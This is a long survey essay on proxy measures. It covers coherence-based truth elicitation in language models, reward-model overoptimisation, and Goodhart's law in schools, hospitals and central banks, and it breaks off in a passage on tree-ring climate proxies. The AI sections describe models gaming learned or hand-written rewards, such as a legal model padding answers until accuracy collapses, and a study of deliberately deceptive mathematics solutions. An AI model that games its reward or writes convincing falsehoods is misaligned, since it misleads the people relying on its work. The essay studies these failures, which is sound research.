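In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a method that is given no answers gets so many right. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability a model assigns to them. In their example, the probability that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and chips is 0.3, and four combinations without mayonnaise have a probability of 0.175 each. Mustard is the most likely answer for burgers alone (0.35, tied with "other") and ketchup for chips alone, but the most likely pair is mayonnaise with both. Philosophers rejected joint probability as a measure of coherence, but some of the difficulty disappears here because all the competing sets answer the same questions.

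On this account the truth comes from the text that the model learned from, much as Lewis's argument needed witnesses with some credibility of their own. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound that makes the dependence explicit. Suppose researchers have N examples with known answers, and choose the full set of answers that best combines agreement with those examples and coherence. Let B be the number of bits needed to describe the right answers using the model's probabilities, which is their coherence with the sign changed. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

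1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N).

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 80% accuracy if B is 100 but only 37% if B is 1,000. The guarantee is strong only when the right answers are already predictable under the model.

The bound also requires some known answers, which the methods were meant to do without. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimising coherence alone is often equivalent to optimising it with known answers, because the model already learned many true answers in training. They also warn that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice.

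One objection is that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the text a model has read and so start with low coherence. This reply is plausible for eccentric theories but less so for mistakes that many writers share. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training text is enough to single out the truth.

In a set of small experiments, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and also wrong solutions designed to convince. A tiny model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them individually. But when the researchers scored solutions to related problems together, using what amounts to Shogenji's measure, the honest solutions scored higher. They conclude that making answers jointly plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being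 truthful. That conclusion goes far beyond the experiments, and they acknowledge that the signal might not detect deception that a model wasn't told to produce.

They also optimised coherence on school mathematics problems with a model of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. When each round relied only on the previous round's answers, the model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers mixed in its original behaviour. After many rounds, the model also produced text that people found unnatural. The researchers recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, but detecting a decline in accuracy requires the right answers.

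### Adding a more prominent cue than truth

The standard benchmarks may overstate how well these methods work, because in most of them truth is probably the most prominent feature, about half the examples are true, and every question has a definite answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested a range of methods, including contrast-consistent search, on data without these advantages. In place of internal coherence maximization, it used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in previous work. This method repeatedly relabels examples, using its own earlier labels as a guide.

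In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to one solution, chosen at random.

| Cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation: extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
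| Tense: past or future instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suspect that agreement does the most damage because it stands out most to the model. Their test with political statements from a fact-checking website supports this. The statements varied in truth and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than truth. When it asked about truth, the labels still matched leaning better for every type of method except the one that combined many probes.

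The researchers tried two remedies. They combined probes, hoping that at least some would track truth, and they trained a probe partly on coherence and partly on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither did so reliably. Cluster normalisation didn't change the overall result either.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, almost every method scored a safe sequence better than a malicious one at most 75% of the time. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 87% with a large model, but 67% with a small one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics. In real use there are no right answers to compare with, so failures like these could go unnoticed.

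### Random errors and systematic errors

If the truth in these methods comes from the training text, it matters how models learn from text that contains both truths and errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (March 2026), Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some versions, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

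Researchers usually measure a model's preference for truth by *pair accuracy*, which is how often it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This can mislead when errors take several forms. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, a quarter contain one kind of error and a quarter contain another. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.25. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although the two wrong solutions together are as probable as the correct one. Krestnikov's broader measure avoids this by dividing the probability of the correct solution by the total for the correct solution and every error that could have occurred. This model then scores 50%.

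| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

The paper's original version explained the preference for truth by how well true answers compress, and its main argument was the jump from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument because the models assigned the correct solutions no more probability with two false rules than with one.

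Some preference for truth remains under the stricter measure. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, compared with 78% when only the one error in the training text is counted. Smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference. In the main experiments, with a single false rule, the correct solutions got between 44% and 49%, and most of the shortfall from 50% was because the false solutions were slightly shorter. With one false rule of a different design, the correct solution got 56%, and Krestnikov can't yet explain why.

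Random errors are like Lewis's independent liars, while a systematic error is like a group of liars who have agreed on a story. Krestnikov's largest models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, so the percentages may not carry over to those. Errors that the training text repeats consistently are still a concern for anyone who optimises coherence using a model's own probabilities, because they may score as high on coherence as the truth does.

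### Comparing a model's probabilities with one another

Researchers can also use coherence to check answers without trying to increase it. In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models obey the *law of total probability*. One question concerned a textile plant that might close. Several sources had made conflicting reports about it, and each source was either careful or careless. Given their records, the probability that a newspaper called the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be

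0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for each of the five numbers in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another. He then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts, measuring the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near one half, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Because Potash had constructed the questions, he could also compare the direct answers with the true probabilities.

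| Model | Rank correlation between gap and error | Average error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Average error when the gap is above 0.5 (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
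| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. Even the coherent answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near one half.

A large gap between the direct answer and the calculated answer means that at least one of them is far from the truth, because the gap can't be larger than their two errors added together. If the answers are 1 apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.5 or more.

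A small gap shows only that the two answers are close to each other, and both may be much too high or much too low. Suppose a model correctly gives the Gazette a 0.258 chance of being careful, but puts the probability of closure at 0.30 if the Gazette is careful and 0.57 if it is careless. Together, these numbers imply a 0.50 probability of closure. If the model also answers 0.50 when asked directly, its answers are perfectly coherent but wrong by 0.81 in log-odds.

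The correlations in the table may make the gap look more useful than it is. The models answered questions that state every number almost perfectly by both routes, while questions with words such as "usually" produced larger gaps and larger errors. Part of the correlation may therefore only reflect the difference between easy and hard questions. On the verbal questions, some of the error also reflects how a model translates "usually" into a number. A gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers were far apart, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

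Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's gaps were more persistent, so asking again would not have removed them.

Answers can also vary for reasons other than incoherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. In earlier research, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

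Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either have an obviously desirable answer or involve high stakes. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into mutually incompatible positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that divides its answers equally between two positions scores 2. The leading models averaged 1.06. Models that researchers had retrained on narrow material, such as insecure code, scored worse by a factor of 1.1 to 2.3. One of them described five incompatible identities when asked who it was. The test is deliberately lenient, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times also gets a perfect score.

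### Optimising a learned reward

Most language model training relies on human preferences, not coherence. People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then learns to score highly on this proxy for people's judgement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of optimising a language model's answers against a learned reward model. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could collect from people, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. They optimised by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, and by best-of-n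 sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

With both methods, the gold score rose at the start and later fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the curve by

gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and the logarithm is natural, the score is 1 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. It is back to about 1 at a distance of 5 and reaches zero at 7.4. On this formula, the whole gain is always gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants. The constants do determine where the peak is, and a developer who sees only the proxy can't observe it.

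Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods have the same problem. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those in the training data, and the rate at which it preferred the models' answers rose and then fell along the same kind of curve. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the original formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

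*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still treats the 2022 curve as the closest earlier result, but notes that it leaves a gap. Gao and his co-authors varied the number of preference judgements used to train the proxy, but found no clear law for how this number changes the curve. Such a law would help a developer decide whether to pay for more judgements or stop training sooner.

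Optimising a learned reward doesn't always fail. Under Kwa and colleagues' theorems, the target can keep rising if the reward's errors are independent of it and have light tails. In 2025, Wen and colleagues used internal coherence maximization to train a reward model without human labels, and then trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to score highly on it. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with human labels. It was better at conversation and safety, but worse at mathematics and coding. However, another reward model judged the comparison, so it could have missed any error it shared with the one used in training.

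Sahoo and Shenk (2026) got a much worse result in *Better Call Reward*, where they wrote the reward by hand instead of learning it from preferences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%.

The share of responses with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11% during training. The reward kept rising with length, so the model learned to use all of the 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) allowed per response, and the limit cut off the answer, which had to be on the last line. Among the 35 or so questions that the model still answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but 35 questions are too few to show that it had improved.

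Sahoo and Shenk also tracked what they called the true reward, which stayed close to zero throughout training. This reward gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that never answers scores the same as one that guesses. Going by the final test figures, the score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035 while the model lost six-sevenths of its correct answers.

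## What happened when institutions rewarded a measure

Sahoo and Shenk could tell that their legal model was getting worse because they tested it on questions with known answers, and the reward did not depend on those answers. Schools, hospitals and governments seldom have such a test. If a school's scores rise after the state starts rewarding high scores, the scores alone can't show whether its pupils have learned more. An observer also needs a second, unrewarded measure of the same target. If the rewarded measure rises and the other does not, the improvement is doubtful. Even then the cause may be unclear, because governments don't decide at random which institutions to reward.

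### The British money supply

In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett studied whether changes in Britain's money supply came before changes in output and prices. Their first results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). A government that trusted this relationship could hope to hold down prices by limiting growth in the money supply.

Britain had monetary targets of some kind from the late 1960s, though only a handful of politicians and officials knew about some of them. *The long road to 1981* describes the authorities as very reluctant to take these targets seriously. That began to change in 1975, when they wanted to placate financial markets, and in 1976 the finance minister, Denis Healey, announced a target for a broad measure of money. Goodhart had already made his remark by then. These dates don't quite fit the usual account,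 in which Britain targeted the money supply and the relationship then collapsed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace the remark to the failure of money targets in the 1980s, which is too late.

Bank regulation had changed before Goodhart spoke. New arrangements in 1971 gave interest rates a greater role, according to the Bank of England's *Does the money supply really matter*. Broad money then grew very fast, and *Nonmonetary and monetary explanations for inflation* notes that the highest peacetime inflation on record followed. So more money still went with higher prices, but the more exact relationship that officials would have needed to decide how much money to allow seems to have broken down. This fits Goodhart's restrained version of his law better than the slogan. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one country over a few years in which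 the price of oil soared.

Argy, Brennan and Stevens explain that governments that published money targets hoped a credible announcement would itself lower people's expectations of inflation. In Britain, officials gradually stopped relying on the money supply alone. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* lists the exchange rate, real interest rates, asset markets and national income among the other things they came to consider. Most central banks now target inflation directly, and *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that their remaining problems are not the kind Goodhart described.

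### Test scores in Kentucky and across the United States

In the early 1990s Kentucky judged its schools by a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, and scores rose quickly. In a RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of the gain was real. Researchers could compare the state scores with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes and that has few consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the national one. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus".

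Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

A gap between two tests can also be innocent, since the state may test material that the national assessment leaves out, and teachers may have taught that material well. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores, and criticizes a much-cited study for not naming the district or the tests.

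Much more data is now available from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026), which compared 628 pairs of two-year trends on state and national tests in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It left out cases where a state had changed its test, and the years 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations.

| Years | Pairs of trends | National test | State tests |
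|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 133 | +0.038 | +0.094 |
| 2011–2013 | 142 | +0.045 | +0.043 |
| 2013–2015 | 26 | −0.001 | +0.084 |
| 2015–2017 | 105 | −0.007 | +0.033 |
| 2017–2019 | 93 | −0.018 | +0.038 |
| 2022–2024 | 129 | −0.002 | +0.050 |

State tests overstated progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. That gap is small, but since 2013 it has made the difference between reporting steady progress and reporting a slight decline. The comparison can't show why the gap exists, because nearly every state attaches consequences to its test and there is no group of states without them to compare against. reardon and colleagues therefore describe the gap without claiming that it proves inflation.

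The inflated scores still carry information, because states that gained more on their own test also tended to gain more on the national one. After allowing for sampling error, the correlation was at least 0.47, and it may be much higher if the state tests contain errors that the researchers couldn't measure. True national trends differ so little between states that predicting the same average change for every state would have a typical error of only about 0.032. The researchers calculate that, since 2015, a corrected prediction from state scores alone has had a typical error of 0.025, which is only modestly better than that, though smaller than the error in the national test's own estimate (0.046).

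### Cheating in Chicago

Koretz's comparison can't show what individual teachers did. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers or administrators who had altered their pupils' answers. They used every answer given by every pupil in grades 3 to 7 who took Chicago's standard test between 1993 and 2000.

Jacob and Levitt reasoned that cheating by teachers should leave two traces. A class's scores should jump in one year and then rise very little or fall in the next, because the pupils didn't learn anything extra. The answer sheets should also look odd. For example, many pupils might give the same run of correct answers, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either trace can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classes with both and subtracted the number expected by chance. Suppose that 5% of honest classes have a suspicious jump, 5% have odd answers,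 and the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 honest classes, we would expect 2.5 to have both. If 15 of the 1,000 classes tested have both, then about 12 teachers have probably cheated.

Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. To check the method, they altered answer sheets themselves. When they corrected six answers for half a class, they caught more than half of the crude alterations and more than a third of the subtle ones, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of classes with an equally large honest gain. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, they found no cheating.

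Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many weak pupils but not in others.

Chicago later obtained the second measure by retesting more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that scores fell steeply in the classes their method had flagged for likely cheating, while classes with large gains and normal answer sheets kept their gains. But cheating explains little of the city's overall improvement. An early version of the work put the share of cheating classrooms at about 2% and attributed no more than 10% of the gains between 1993 and 1999 to cheating, according to The Chicago Reporter.

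### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001 the British government published an annual star rating for every health service organisation in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers who missed the most important targets risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror".

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, yet some reached only 40% in 1999–2000. After this target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that the same target applied throughout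 the UK, but only England built it into such a ranking.

The rest of the UK also provides a comparison for planned operations. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries did not have star ratings, and their reported waits had generally not improved. This is good evidence that the English system changed the reported numbers. However, the organisations being judged supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically.

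Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures. In 2002–03, most hospital organisations reported seeing at least 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. The official figures were much too high, but the patients' figure also rose by eight percentage points. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that alone wouldn't explain the rise, so some of the improvement was probably real.

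The average wait can also rise when the longest wait falls. If two patients wait 14 months and two wait 2 months, the average is 8 months. If the hospital instead treats the first two after 11 months by making the other two wait 6, nobody waits more than a year, but the average rises to 8.5.

### How people raised the numbers

Bevan and Hood document several kinds of gaming. In the most harmful case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some emergency departments brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when performance was measured. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list similar responses in schools, including a narrower curriculum and triage, in which teachers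 concentrate on some pupils at the expense of others.

Other organisations altered the record. A third of ambulance services "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. At some of them, a graph of response times showed a spike at eight minutes, where accurate figures would have declined gradually. Nine hospital organisations improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some hospitals met a target for moving patients from trolleys into beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

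Institutions could also change who was counted and when. The share of emergency calls classed as most urgent ranged from under 10% to over 50% across ambulance services. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. According to anecdotal reports, surgeons avoided high-risk patients once the government published death rates.

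An audit can find an altered waiting list, but the eye hospital could have recorded every appointment honestly and still harmed its patients. Somebody had to look at the patients outside the target to find that harm. The star ratings as a whole had the same weakness. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

### Citations and scientific awards

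Scientists' careers depend partly on the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared the h-index with awards given by other scientists, who need not consider citation counts. They found that the correlation between the two has declined since the h-index came into wide use.

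This looks like Goodhart's law, but the timing alone doesn't show that scientists were gaming the index. Koltun and Hafner found that a version which divides the credit for each paper among its authors has stayed more closely correlated with awards, which suggests that longer author lists are part of the problem. If ten scientists each write one paper alone and each paper gets 20 citations, they all have an h-index of 1. Putting all ten names on every paper would raise each scientist's h-index to 10. They might do this to raise their scores, or because research in their field now requires large teams. Awards are also an imperfect second measure, since committees can change what they reward.

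### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

In the examples so far, people knew that the measure and the target were different things. Accounting researchers study cases where people lose sight of the difference, which Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler call *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier starts to act as if the customer survey score were their happiness.

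In experiments published in 2012, people acting as managers tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when it worked against the strategy the measure was supposed to represent. Paying them for the measure strengthened this tendency. To test whether this was simple self-interest, the researchers removed the incentive in one version and made it costly to maximise the measure in another. The tendency persisted in both. Pay strengthened the tendency less when it was based on several measures of the same strategy instead of one.

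In a follow-up study, managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, but merely taking part in the discussion did not seem to have the same effect. Paul Black and colleagues later found that giving managers a measure can cause surrogation even when their pay doesn't depend on it. If so, removing the reward won't always restore a measure's usefulness.

Surrogation may also explain some scandals. Tayler and Michael Harris argue that the American bank Wells Fargo set out to build long relationships with customers, measured this strategy by how many products each customer bought, and came to pursue that number instead. Employees opened fraudulent accounts on a huge scale. Laboratory experiments can't show how much of the fraud came from confusing the measure with the strategy and how much came from pressure to hit sales targets.

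### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues trace all these cases to the pressure an imperfect proxy creates once people reward or select by it. Oliver Braganza, one of the four researchers, argues in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that nobody can avoid such proxies, because anyone pursuing a goal has limited information about it.

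A proxy can fail without anyone cheating. On one theory of evolution, a peacock's large tail was at first a useful sign of a healthy mate. Peahens preferred larger tails, so tails kept growing until the harm to survival outweighed the advantage in mating.

The theory also describes forces that limit the damage. A firm whose internal targets lead it to make useless products will lose its customers, so its managers have a reason to watch for the problem. Organisations can add a second measure for whatever the first one neglects, then a third when people neglect something else. Braganza calls this a "proxy treadmill", and its drawback is that staff spend more and more of their time on measurement.

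The theory helps us spot the same mechanism in different places, but it is hard to test. It predicts a pressure towards failure that other forces can cancel, so it is consistent with both proxies that fail and proxies that work. To predict what would happen in Kentucky's schools, we would have to know beforehand how strong each force was. Competition is also an incomplete remedy, since it selects firms by profit, which Braganza describes as a proxy for welfare.

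The comparison with peacocks is also difficult because evolution has no goal. Kentucky's parents wanted their children to read well, so we can say what failed when only the test scores rose. But a peacock whose tail attracts mates may leave more descendants even if the tail shortens its life.

Braganza gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat tail. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, or set up rat farms. He calls the story well documented but cites no records for it in the interview. Even if the story is accurate, it shows only how people collected the bounty. Without a count of rats before and after, we can't tell whether the policy left the city with more of them.

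### Do published cases exaggerate the problem?

People remember the Hanoi rat bounty because it backfired. Suppose 100 institutions reward a measure, and 20 fail badly while 80 succeed. If researchers and journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes, and may conclude that rewarding a measure usually goes wrong.

Schools offer some evidence of how large this effect might be. Two earlier studies of selected states, from the 1990s and 2003–2005, found that state tests overstated two-year progress by about 0.08 standard deviations. Reardon and colleagues used much broader data and found a gap a little over half that size. The estimates may differ because the earlier studies covered only selected states, or because the gap shrank. The gap also varies a lot over time, and data from 2011 to 2013 alone would have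 shown none.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because people who game a measure try to hide it. Bevan and Hood found that evidence of gaming in England mostly came to light by chance, through particular inquiries and anecdotes. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Those figures could be too low if other organisations hid their gaming better, or too high if inspectors chose places where they expected to find it.

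The best protection against both biases is to check institutions that nobody suspects. When Chicago retested classrooms in 2002, it included some chosen at random, and those kept their gains.

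## How philosophers of science decide whether a measure tracks its target

Chicago's retest could expose cheating only because the city trusted the second set of scores. But the second test is also just a measure, and anyone who tries to check it against reading ability has to use another test. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, found the same difficulty in the history of the thermometer and called it the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, sets out the problem in four steps.

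1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. For this we need a law that gives the value of X for each value of Y.
4. To test the law we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but we have no values of X until we know the law.

### Thermometers that disagree

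Early investigators filled thermometers with different liquids, marked each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. The thermometers gave different readings at every temperature except those two.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three liquids put these five temperatures in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them. A guarantee that a higher measure means a higher target concerns only order, so this difference doesn't affect it. The claim that the target rises *on average* also depends on the distances, because we can't average gains without knowing which are equal. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that the physicist Ernst Mach thought "equal" had no meaning here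 until people chose a standard liquid.

A water thermometer even puts some temperatures in the wrong order, in a range that the table skips. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C and then expands, returning to its original volume at about 8 °C. The thermometer's reading therefore falls at first, and is the same at 0 and 8 °C.

We can find this fault without knowing the true temperature. Suppose we put several thermometers in a bowl of ice-cold water and leave it in a warm room. The mercury, alcohol and air thermometers rise steadily, while the water thermometer falls before it rises. Anyone who trusted the water thermometer would have to believe that a warm room first cools cold water, and that three thermometers using different substances all happen to be wrong in the same way. This is C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses, applied to thermometers.

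Comparing thermometers doesn't show which liquid expands evenly. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture he calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

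In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault looked for a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, so he chose air thermometers.

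A type of thermometer can pass Regnault's test and still be wrong. Water thermometers made of the same glass would agree with each other even though their readings would all fall as the temperature rose from 0 to 4 °C. The test also could not have helped Regnault choose between two types that each passed but disagreed with each other. Agreement between different types can also be weak evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics preferred other methods that gave different results. According to NYU, Chang thought the critics' methods were individually no better established than Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

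Chang's solution to the circle is *epistemic iteration*, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one and use the better one to correct the first. People began with their sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that a rising column of liquid usually meant more heat. They then used the instruments to find where their senses go wrong, for example when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, which allowed physicists to estimate the error of the air thermometer.

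The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes this approach as coherentist, because each round succeeds by improving the fit between theory and instruments. The impossibility theorems still apply, so a better fit doesn't guarantee a more accurate thermometer. But each round also added new readings from real bowls of water, and those readings could have disagreed.

### Measurement as inference from a model

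The philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes an *indication*, such as the height of the mercury, from an *outcome*, which is a claim about the thing measured. *The Epistemology of Measurement*, his doctoral thesis, argues that measuring a quantity means estimating its value in an idealised model of a physical process. The model describes how the instrument responds to the quantity and to everything else that affects the instrument, and we use the model to infer the outcome from the indication.

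Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, give the example of a rain gauge that has collected 35 mm of water. Wind carries some rain past the gauge, so a meteorologist who knows the wind speed might correct the figure to 41 mm. Another meteorologist, who already knows how much rain fell, could use the same 35 mm to estimate the wind speed.

Suppose the gauge collects 37 mm on a calm day, when no correction is necessary. That is more water than it collected on the windy day, even though more rain fell on the windy day. On Tal's account, we had no reason to expect the uncorrected reading to follow the rainfall. A rise in the reading counts as a rise in the target only if it remains after the correction and the model is good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a good enough model must fit what we know about the quantity, and different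 instruments and models must give compatible outcomes. Neither condition would reveal an influence that everyone had left out of their models.

### Tree rings that stopped following the temperature

Scientists who study the climate of past centuries have no thermometer readings, so they reconstruct temperatures from natural proxies such as tree rings. In cold places, trees often form denser wood in warm summers. Esper and Frank (2009), in *Divergence pitfalls in tree-ring research*, call the conversion of such measurements into degrees Celsius the cornerstone of these reconstructions.

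1. Sample many trees where cold limits growth, and measure the densest wood in each year's ring.
2. Remove the effect of age, since density changes as a tree gets older whatever the weather. Researchers fit a smooth curve to each tree's record and keep only the departures from it.
3. Average the trees for each year.
4. Scale the result so that its mean and spread match those of measured temperatures over some period.
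5. Check it against measured temperatures from other years, then apply the same scale to the centuries before thermometers.

If summers in the matching period averaged 10 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8, a ring 1.5 standard deviations denser than average implies a summer of 11.2 °C.

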